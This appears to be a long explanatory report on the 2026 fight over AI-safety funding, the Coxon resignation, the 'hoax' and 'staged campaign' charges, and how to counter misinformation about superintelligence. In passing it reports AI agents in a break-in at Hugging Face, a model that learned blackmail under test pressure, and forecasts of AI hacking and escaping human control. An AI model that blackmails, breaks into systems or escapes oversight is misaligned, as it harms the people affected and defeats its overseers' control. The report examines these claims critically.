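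Another explanation is that people are alarmed by real events. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) attributes the industry super PAC's troubles partly to the year's incidents with rogue AI and the backlash that followed. The break-in at Hugging Face was real, though donors helped pay for the investigation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which studied the agents' behaviour with METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

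### Paid videos

There is much better evidence that safety groups pay for publicity, because they say so themselves. For about a decade, donors mostly tried to persuade governments, universities and other elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the groups have recently started paying people with large online audiences to reach the public.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has reached large audiences by paying YouTube creators. The videos on its own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while a single video that it paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million. It also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, that got 1.8 million views. One of its collaborations is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

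The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme it launched in 2025 and, according to the application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. That would be $1.2 million a year, compared with the $10 million or more that Build American AI announced for advertising. Some grants on the safety side are larger. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to another, Rational Animations. Kurzgesagt covers science in general, so much of its grant money may have had nothing to do with AI.

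The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced video makers, requires that 60% of what they post during those weeks is about AI's effects on society. The rule doesn't specify what the videos should conclude, and a video about automation at work counts. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs. But the programme has a view about what its fellows should learn. Its closing event in Berkeley included a panel on how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe.

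The safety group AIGSI × AISGF is even more open about wanting to persuade people. Its fundraising page promises "targeted advertising" and "automating persuasion on the threat". It also describes a chatbot that argues the case, under the heading "Automated x-risk-pilling", slang for converting people to a belief in existential risk. The group says that when both sides get to present their arguments, "our side wins". The Forecasting Research Institute's project is evidence against that, since the sceptics barely changed their views after eight weeks of argument.

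The payments matter less than whether viewers knew about them. The Inquirer calls ControlAI's collaboration "paid" and the SciShow episode "sponsored", but it doesn't report what either video told viewers about the funding. A critic at fromjason.xyz lists ControlAI among the sources Green cites in his videos about AI, so some viewers have heard its name, but a citation doesn't reveal that the group paid. The Future of Life Institute advertises its programme on its website, which most viewers would never visit. The Inquirer doesn't report whether the institute's grantees or the Frame fellows named their backers on screen, and Weiss-Blatt doesn't report whether Kurzgesagt or Rational Animations did.

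Safety videos should name their sponsors, just as Build American AI's influencers should have named theirs. A video that does so is more honest than the influencers' posts, but one that doesn't is no better than those posts, even if everything in it is true.

Presenters also don't necessarily share the views in the episodes they are paid to make. Green, who presented the sponsored episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants to expose viewers to a variety of views.

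### Whether regulation would help Anthropic

Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it should restrain. A safety rule can favor large companies by costing every company the same amount. If the required tests cost $5 million a year, a company with annual sales of $10 billion will spend 0.05% of its sales on them, while a startup with annual sales of $20 million will spend a quarter.

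Sacks makes this charge against Anthropic, and some of the industry's critics agree with him. *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, argues that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The critic at fromjason.xyz calls the warnings a strategy to "kill open source", meaning AI models that anyone can download and change.

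Some of the safety groups' proposals fit this description. According to Weiss-Blatt, the Center for AI Safety once proposed a ban on open-source models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. The limit would have banned Llama 2, which Meta gave away in 2023. Anthropic doesn't give its models away, so the ban would have removed some of its competitors without affecting its own products. The Future of Life Institute, however, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which it said would apply to fewer than ten systems at the time. These rules would have affected the biggest companies and spared nearly all startups, at least until training on that scale became common.

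Other groups want policies that would ruin Anthropic. Connor Leahy, whom Weiss-Blatt identifies with ControlAI, has called for a 20-year pause in developing advanced AI, which is what Anthropic exists to build. An organiser of Stop AI, a small protest group, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office for 30 days. It is hard to believe that these people are working for the company's commercial benefit, though they might help it by accident if legislators rejected a ban and passed a milder law that Anthropic preferred.

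The charge is more plausible against Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. The group has presented its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although Anthropic was then worth $380 billion. A voter who saw that slogan would hardly guess that a technology company was funding the group. Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047.

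This shows that Anthropic spends money to get regulation, but not why. A company that sincerely feared its own technology would do the same. A sincere company and a self-interested one would act differently if they had to choose between a rule that mainly burdened the largest developers and one that mainly burdened small ones. Hashim and Irwin also report that money from employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic has gone into the safety side's campaigns. Employees of OpenAI have no obvious reason to pay for rules designed to help a competitor.

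The donors' own investments are a more serious problem. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic, so they have a financial interest in a company whose regulation the groups they fund try to influence. Stan reports that the next wave of safety funding, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. This is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't support Sacks's claim, because funders who are waiting for AI shares to rise have a reason to avoid anything that would make the price crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would really hurt them.

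### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, lists charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. The firearm charge is for the Molotov cocktail, because federal law counts incendiary devices as firearms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint. California prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty.

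Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" and their incendiary rhetoric for the attack. Some evidence suggests that Moreno-Gama shared their fears. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that, according to the federal complaint, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Posts on a Substack account in his name discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Prosecutors say he travelled to California to kill Altman and carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

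His lawyer says that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and she accuses prosecutors of a "false narrative" that oversimplifies the facts (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Police were also investigating whether he had help. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. No court had ruled on the allegations or the defence when these reports were published.

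Both accounts of his motive could be true. A psychotic person can act on a fear that many healthy people share, and the illness may explain why that person acted when the others didn't. Even if the writings are his, they show only what he believed about AI, not what made him violent or that anyone encouraged him.

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of fears about a co-founder of Stop AI. According to the group, he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and alerted the police. Weiss-Blatt, who had been warning of something like this since 2024, argues that if you tell people a company is about to kill everyone they love, some of them will conclude that anything is justified to stop it.

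That is a reasonable worry, and some of what she quotes goes well beyond predicting a disaster. Another Stop AI organiser wrote about OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead", and suggested that a reasonable response to the danger would leave many AI developers with "a bullet put through their head". The first accuses people of a murderous intention they don't have, and the second comes close to recommending murder. By contrast, "this technology could kill everyone" is a forecast, and most people who believe it reject violence.

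Weiss-Blatt sometimes blurs this difference. She accurately quotes Yudkowsky as writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, but later in the same review she refers to "advocates for 'bombing data centers'" without mentioning governments. Yudkowsky's proposal may be dangerous, since bombing another country's data centre might start a war, but he was proposing action by states, not by individuals.

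Her account of Stop AI also makes the first and third claims harder to combine. She says that, unlike most of the groups she studies, it has no rich donors and runs on volunteers. So the "complex" doesn't fund the group whose language she finds most alarming. The complex's donors could still have helped spread the belief that the volunteers acted on, but that is much harder to show than a grant.

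People who sincerely believe a catastrophe is coming can't be expected to keep quiet because a listener might turn violent. Warnings about climate change, abortion and war carry the same danger. But speakers can choose their words carefully, condemn violence plainly, and avoid describing employees of AI companies as murderers, all without lowering their estimate of the risk.

### People who lose money by warning

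If the alarm were mainly a business, the people raising it would usually gain from it. Some do, including researchers on grants and creators with sponsors, but others have given up money or jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement restricting what he could say, although he expected refusing to cost him about $2 million. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about AI's dangers.

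A sacrifice like this is good evidence that a person is sincere, but it isn't evidence that they are right, because people also give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. These three are also exceptional, since most people who warn about AI haven't had millions of dollars to give up.

The idea that AI could escape control is also much older than the funding, so donors didn't invent it. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Even in 2017, worldwide spending on AI safety was probably only about $9 million. Donors may still be responsible for much of the attention the idea gets now, which is the more careful version of the argument.

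### Why funding doesn't refute a claim

People can profit from fear of a real danger, as smoke alarm companies do from fear of fires. Adelstein makes the same point about AI when he says that the agreement of some wealthy people that the risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Whether AI could escape human control has to be judged from the technology and the reasoning, not from the donors' finances.

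Funding does matter when people have to rely on someone's word. If a researcher says that a test went badly and nobody else can see the results, it helps to know who pays the researcher. Funding can also distort people's impression of how common a view is. Suppose that 10 out of 100 equally well-informed researchers expect a catastrophe, and a donor pays those ten to make videos. A viewer who sees only their videos will greatly overestimate how many researchers expect one. But the ten held that view before they were paid, and the money doesn't affect the quality of their arguments.

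The same reasoning applies to the people who make the accusation. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, describes Sacks as having "extensive AI and crypto investments". If Moskovitz's money refuted warnings about AI, Sacks's investments would refute his reassurances, and a16z's would refute its objections to SB 1047. Arguing about motives in this way teaches nobody anything about AI, so anyone who thinks Sacks deserves an answer on the merits has to give Yudkowsky one too.

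Some of Weiss-Blatt's best criticism does not depend on who funds the people she criticizes. In the documentary, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a safety research group called Palisade Research, says that Anthropic's model learned to blackmail "on its own". She replies that the researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts to get that result. Viewers can check her reply against what Anthropic published about the test.

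Her reply to Leahy is less convincing. Leahy says in the film that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on developing AI, and she calls this false because laws on discrimination, consumer protection and privacy already apply to AI. They do, but many of them govern how companies use a system, not whether they may build it. She and Leahy partly disagree about what counts as regulating AI "development", and knowing who funds Leahy wouldn't help to settle that.

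## The September 2026 resignation and the charges of deception

In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Within a week, the president and his allies were calling the alarm a hoax or a staged operation. Later that month, an AI watchdog answered that industry insiders were behind much of the backlash.

### Seven posts and a week of replies

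On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts, Coxon wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By 25 September the first post had 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (The number of people who saw it was smaller, because some saw it more than once.)

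Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. He thinks Coxon's thread spread so much further because colleagues publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone at "greater than 10% within the next decade". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that it was a time for "extreme caution".

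The replies probably helped, but three resignations are too few to show that they did. Coxon's thread also came two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, so people had a recent example to connect it with. The *Wall Street Journal* had published an article quoting him 18 minutes before the thread.

Hubinger's reply lost some of its qualifications as people repeated it. In the summary of his own post, paddo changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which cuts ten years to about four. According to the summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan yet. In paddo's fuller account, Hubinger said it had no plan that was "clearly on track", so the company could have a plan but doubt that it will work.

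Coxon himself sounded calmer in interviews. According to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), he told Anderson Cooper on 9 September that people didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. That is consistent with his thread, which was about the next few years, but someone who saw only the interview would get a very different idea of his views from someone who saw only the thread.

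On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon said similar things. On 13 September Amodei said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. More than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed the idea of pacing in July, before the resignation, according to Johnston.

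Meanwhile, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation), a military term for a campaign to influence what people think. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that they tied the supposed psyop to the coming elections and to the threat that open-source AI posed to the big companies.

President Trump joined in on 14 September with six posts on his network, Truth Social. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster" and saying the latest hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that day he phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference run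 by the *All-In* hosts. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Conservative websites took up the theme. On 15 September, Pinsker (2026) included "AI doomerism" among the psyops in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*. Three days later, Welborn (2026) published *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, whose title presupposes that someone was orchestrating one.

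### What Coxon claimed

Coxon's thread is short, but it mixes claims that people could check now with forecasts and with judgements about how the companies should behave.

| What Coxon wrote | Kind of claim | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| He did pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years | Fact | Employment records |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Fact about beliefs | An anonymous survey of employees |
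| Many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press than in private | Fact | Internal messages |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources" | Forecast | Later events, though "soon" has no date |
| The world is not on track to prevent a global race | Forecast | Later events |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Agreement on how much risk is acceptable, and on the alternatives |
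| A temporary ban on improving AI may be necessary | Judgement that depends on a forecast | Evidence on whether milder measures would work |

The thread gives only a total of three years for Coxon's time at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that was at OpenAI, but accounts differ on how long he was at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months. The Daily Caller, which paddo cites, reports that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most, and some critics say six. Neither version contradicts the thread, but many readers probably assumed that he had been at Anthropic for longer, and his time there affects how much he could have learned about what its executives say in private.

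His colleagues' replies partly support the claim about beliefs. Hubinger confirmed that people at Anthropic sincerely think AI could kill everyone, but his estimate covers ten years, well past the end of the decade. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% falls before the end of 2030. The replies also came only from people who chose to respond, and a researcher who thought the fear was overblown had good reasons to stay out of an argument that tens of millions of people were watching.

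He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although his judgement that the companies are irresponsible can sound like a report of something he saw. He was worried about what would happen next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." In the thread, he also objects to a private company deciding to enter such a race. A person could accept every fact he reported and still disagree with him because they think a careful company in the race is better than none.

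The word "whistleblower" in Mills's headline is somewhat misleading. It usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, such as a falsified safety test. Coxon mainly disclosed that his colleagues were frightened, and several of them soon said so under their own names.

The evidence that Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger is weaker than paddo claims. Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei's essay said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". From this, paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. But Coxon's posts say that AI "could" kill everyone, and two people can both believe this while one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 50%. They may also disagree about whether American companies could stop without a less careful developer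 overtaking them.

### "Hoax" as a factual claim

Calling a warning a hoax implies that the people behind it know it is false. That is a charge of disinformation, and it needs the same kind of evidence as any other such charge. Trump's main argument, quoted in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026), was to ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

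If regulation would bankrupt these companies, then asking for it is some evidence that their leaders mean what they say. Sacks has long answered Trump's question differently, arguing that regulation would help Anthropic by burdening its competitors. That gives the company a motive, but it contradicts Trump's premise that regulation would be ruinous. A third possibility is that, as paddo thinks, Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing", in which case the call for pacing is weak evidence of sincerity either way.

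The hoax theory is harder to apply to Coxon because, by his account, he left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares, which employees get after six months. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still had shares in OpenAI, though, so he could profit if frightening talk makes AI companies look more valuable, as some critics believe, or lose money if it leads to a ban.

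Trump also made the warning easier to dismiss by changing it. He wrote about robots "marching into our Cities", but Coxon's thread is about software that can hack, make discoveries and gain power, and does not mention robots. Anyone who has seen the *Terminator* films will recognise Trump's version and may not notice that he answered a different claim.

Some of the other claims in Trump's posts were easier to check, but he gave no source for them. He wrote that Chinese president Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would not obstruct AI, but didn't say where. RTL Today reports that China's minister of state security had published a warning about AI's danger to national security the day before. The warning doesn't strictly contradict Trump's claim, since a government can fear a technology and still promote it. Trump also wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because it was too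 hard to get permits in the US. Stan confirms that Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finland, but notes that Trump cited no statement from Google about the reason.

### Was the alarm staged?

Calling something "staged" can mean several things. Suppose five restaurant owners oppose a new parking fee. If they sign a joint letter to the local newspaper, they are coordinating openly, as most campaigns do. If they plan five separate letters and each pretends not to know about the others, they are hiding the coordination, and readers will mistake one campaign for five independent opinions. If one of them then tells a reporter that they have never discussed the matter, that is a lie. None of this affects whether the fee would hurt their business.

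There was certainly some coordination over Coxon's resignation, because the *Wall Street Journal* quoted him 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he must have talked to the newspaper first. Critics also pointed out that three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo attributes the timing to a press embargo, in which reporters get a story early and agree not to publish it until a set time. People who want to publicize a message when they leave a company often arrange one. The three accounts may also have known in advance, but they didn't need to, because the *Journal*'s article had been public for up to half an hour by then.

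The more serious evidence came on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), posted on the conservative forum Free Republic, copies the post in which Pirate Wires announced the story. In it, Pirate Wires described DEY. as representing many of the most prominent people in AI safety, attributed the claim to unnamed "familiar sources", and said that Coxon had earlier insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisations.

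One source, said to have direct knowledge, added that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that these overlapped with Coxon's announcement. This is the most important detail in the report, because it would mean that the firm knew the resignation was coming. It is also the detail with the least support, since it comes from one anonymous person. If the report is right about the bookings, whether Coxon lied depends on the order of events and on what exactly he said:

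- DEY. might have been helping him before he posted the thread. If he knew this when he denied working with anyone, the denial was a lie.
- The firm might have offered its help after the thread became famous, when he would have been getting more requests than one person could answer. If he had made the denial before that, it was true when he made it.
- He might have accepted a favour from someone at the firm without thinking of it as "working with" an organisation. The denial would then be misleading, but the argument would be partly about the meaning of a phrase.

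Dated emails between Coxon and the firm, together with the full wording and date of his denial, would distinguish these cases. If he did have professional help, he should have said so. Viewers who see Coxon and Soares on different programmes will naturally assume they reached the same conclusion separately, and would want to know if one firm had arranged both interviews.

The story became stronger as others repeated it. A day later, Smith's (2026) *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* presented it to readers of RedState, a conservative site. "Receipts" is slang for documentary proof, but Pirate Wires had cited sources, not documents, when it announced its story. Pirate Wires also went beyond its own evidence when it said that the public should know who was "behind" the panic, since booking a person's interviews does not mean inventing what the person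 says in them.

About two weeks before the Pirate Wires report, Sacks and his co-hosts had made a much larger claim, about an operation tied to the elections. Nothing in the report concerns the elections or open-source AI. Anyone alleging an operation on that scale would also have to account for Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Pachocki, who still worked at the companies Coxon was accusing. A PR firm that can book television appearances would still find it hard to get a company's head of alignment science to announce that his employer might help to kill everyone.

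Some critics also claimed that money could be traced to the campaign through fellowships for safety advocates. paddo, who otherwise dismisses the charge of staging, calls these claims thin but adds that nobody had answered them.

### Was the backlash staged?

In an analysis published in Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston argues that the people alleging a paid campaign were largely running one themselves. He writes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

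He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the idea that AI safety is a bought-and-paid-for movement. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, but they rose sharply just after Coxon resigned.

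Many of the busiest accounts were linked to organisations with an interest in the outcome. Johnston names the super PAC Leading the Future and its investor a16z, the political groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. The White House had reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism".

That is useful evidence about who was speaking, but weaker evidence that anyone organised them. Johnston picked the accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so it is no surprise that they promoted it. The method also can't show what share of all critics had ties to the industry. Suppose 2,000 accounts criticised AI safety that month. Forty of them belonged to people with industry ties, who posted 50 times each, and the other 1,960 belonged to people without ties, who posted about twice each.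 A researcher who looked at the 60 busiest accounts would find that two-thirds had industry ties, although 98% of the critics had none. (The forty might still have had a lot of influence, since they wrote about a third of the posts.)

The sudden rise isn't good evidence of a plan either. When a referee awards a doubtful penalty in a cup final, thousands of supporters complain at once, many in the same words, without anyone organising them. Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay reached an enormous audience, and sincere critics of AI safety would have reacted at the same time as paid ones. Johnston himself thinks Amodei's essay probably explains the attention to METR. Posts supporting Coxon must have risen just as sharply, and by the same reasoning someone could call them a campaign.

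He also reports evidence that doesn't fit a single campaign. Some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and thought the fears were industry hype, so they would be unlikely to take instructions from an industry-funded super PAC.

At least one of the nine lines is also an ordinary policy argument. If an AI company already has to pay for the damage its products cause, it has a reason to be careful even without new rules. People can sensibly debate this, for example by replying that a company can't pay compensation for human extinction. Putting the argument on a list of "attacks" makes the people who hold it look like participants in a smear.

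Better evidence of coordination would be a shared script, messages setting a time to post, or unusual phrases that appeared first in the accounts with industry ties and later elsewhere. Comparing those accounts with critics without such ties would also help. If both groups reacted at the same speed and in the same words, the resignation alone could explain the rise.

Much of the activity was public. Trump posted under his own name and Sacks spoke on his own podcast, so anyone could see that they were on the same side and discount what they said. Johnston's evidence doesn't show that either man knowingly said anything false. The charge of concealment is more plausible for the commentators whose links to the industry Johnston calls uncertain, but he hasn't shown that anybody paid them.

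Johnston is also a party to this dispute. According to Plagiarism Today, his organisation, the Midas Project, investigates AI companies and runs Model Republic, where his analysis appeared. Earlier in the year he had helped expose accounts connected to Build American AI, so he had reason to suspect the same people again. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. But he is less cautious about "tabloid pieces that look as if they may have been planted", and the other side had the same kind of suspicion about Coxon's interviews.

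In November, Model Republic published stronger evidence of hidden payment. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, reports that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid to share articles favourable to the AI industry. The campaigns appear to have gone through a marketing company called Urban Legend and had lasted for over a year. Some of the articles defended selling chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of payment, but one was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, which was also on Johnston's list.

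If Dowdell is right, some of the hostility to "doomers" on X was undisclosed advertising. But the claim is qualified with "probably", and a labelled post that names one client doesn't show who paid for the unlabelled ones. The campaigns also began long before Coxon resigned and covered several subjects. They make it more plausible that some of September's posts were paid for, but they don't show which ones or how many.

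### Attention, belief and party

Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the salience of AI (how prominent it is in people's minds) rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. The comparison doesn't show how large the rise was. If salience had risen by only one percentage point over the year, a two-point rise in a week would be enough to make the claim true.

Salience is also different from belief. Someone who had just heard that AI might kill everyone would be thinking about AI more, and so would someone who had just heard the president call that a hoax. The Seismic Foundation had found earlier that existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. To find out whether it still did, a pollster would have to ask the same question again, preferably after a few months, since people frightened by a week of headlines may go back to worrying about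 their jobs.

Politicians, at least, divided more clearly along party lines than they had before. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against punishing states that regulate AI. After Trump's posts in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan. The Senate vote isn't exactly comparable, because a senator could defend the states' right to regulate AI without fearing human extinction. But Trump had put AI risk in the same category as climate change and the Russia investigation, which most Americans already see as partisan.

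The division wasn't complete. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", and the religious and populist part of the American right had been suspicious of the AI industry long before September. Bernie Sanders had started drafting a bill to pause AI development before Coxon resigned, so the episode didn't create his position.

The effect on ordinary supporters of the two parties is less clear. Republicans may have become less worried because Trump told them the danger was a hoax, or more worried because they had heard about it for the first time. A rise in public attention to the issue is compatible with both. The clearest test would be to ask the same people about the same risk before and after 14 September and compare the changes in each party. Opposition to data centres is a poor substitute for that test. Voters rejected them in nearly all of November's local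 ballots, two months after Trump had praised them, but people can object to a data centre's electricity use without having any opinion about superintelligence.

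## Preventing and correcting false claims

Many of the people who shared the story of the drone that killed its operator probably never saw Vice's corrections.

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) was the first extended study of how to deal with false claims about superintelligence. Hardly anyone had studied false claims about AI, so Baum drew mostly on research on climate change and other disputed subjects.

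### Baum's nine measures

Baum would rather prevent false claims than correct them, because people keep using information after they learn it is false. In one kind of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, and then learned that there hadn't been any chemicals. They could report the correction when asked, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

| Measure | Why it might work |
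|---|---|
| **Preventing false claims** | |
| Teach prominent people about superintelligence | They pass on what they know, and it's easier to inform people who haven't made up their minds |
| Damage the reputations of people who make false claims | Scholars and politicians need others to trust them |
| Put pressure on companies that mislead the public | Companies need customers, investors and staff |
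| Steer journalists towards questions that are really open | They get two sides and some drama without reopening settled questions |
| Ban deception by law | Courts can punish it, as one did with American tobacco companies |
| **Correcting false claims** | |
| Build agreement among experts and publicise it | People tend to believe what they think experts agree on |
| Reassure people whom the facts threaten | People resist facts that clash with their worldview or make them feel worthless |
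| Warn people before they meet the claim | They never store it in memory as true |
| Explain in detail what is wrong and what is right | They have something to put in place of the mistake |

Baum's model for teaching prominent people is the courses that climate scientists gave to television weather presenters. Many viewers trust these presenters on climate, although they are trained to forecast the weather for the next few days. Most AI researchers are in a similar position because they work on topics related to superintelligence but not on superintelligence itself.

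He prefers prevention because correction is hard, not because evidence shows that prevention works. Researchers had written so little about prevention that the paper "had to be a bit more creative", according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. The best evidence was an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to a random group of US state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. About 1% of these legislators later had a statement publicly faulted, compared with nearly 3% of the others. The relative difference is large, but it comes from only a handful of politicians.

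People have since tried several of the measures in the AI debate, though not in controlled experiments. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that panellists at the Frame Fellowship's closing event told video makers to look for ideas in research papers, which is roughly what Baum had in mind. At the same event, Drew Spartz explained how he had put "murder" in his title, so some of the audience may also have learned how to exaggerate a paper.

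People in the debate now routinely try to damage their opponents' reputations. Scott Wiener publicly called the jail claim about SB 1047 false, and Model Republic exposed the fake reporters at Acutus. In September 2026 each side tried to discredit the other by alleging a paid campaign, often on thin evidence. Baum had warned that attacking reputations can make the critic look like an enemy of free speech, and that some contrarians enjoy the attention.

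He expected little from the law. The US government's case against the tobacco companies began in 1999, and an appeal court didn't uphold the verdict until 2009. AI changes too fast for that, and much about superintelligence is impossible to prove in court. But in 2025 California passed SB 53, which forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of those models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover investors, campaigners or presidents. A company could break this law by hiding an alarming test result, but not by making an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong.

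Baum also advised keeping superintelligence out of party politics, and he was encouraged that the first American bills on AI had sponsors from both parties. Keeping the issue nonpartisan became much harder after Trump called the danger a hoax.

### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument, and showing how it misleads, before they encounter it. The name comes from vaccines, because people get a weak dose of the argument together with the means to resist it. An inoculation against bad reporting of AI tests might say, "You may soon see a headline saying that an AI tried to kill someone. Before you share it, find out whether the victim was real and what the testers told the AI to do."

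The technique has a moderate effect. In a 2010 meta-analysis that Baum cites, John Banas and Stephen Rains estimated it at 0.43 standard deviations compared with no message at all. This means the average person who got the warning resisted persuasion better than about two-thirds of the people who didn't. The benefits are smaller outside the laboratory. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube in 2022, and viewers became about five percentage points better at recognising the techniques when tested within a day. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2025, the effects of written and video warnings could last for a month, and reminders helped.

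One danger is that people become suspicious of everything. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news, they found that players had become more likely to call any news false, even when it was true. People who had learned to distrust frightening stories about AI might have dismissed the real break-in at Hugging Face.

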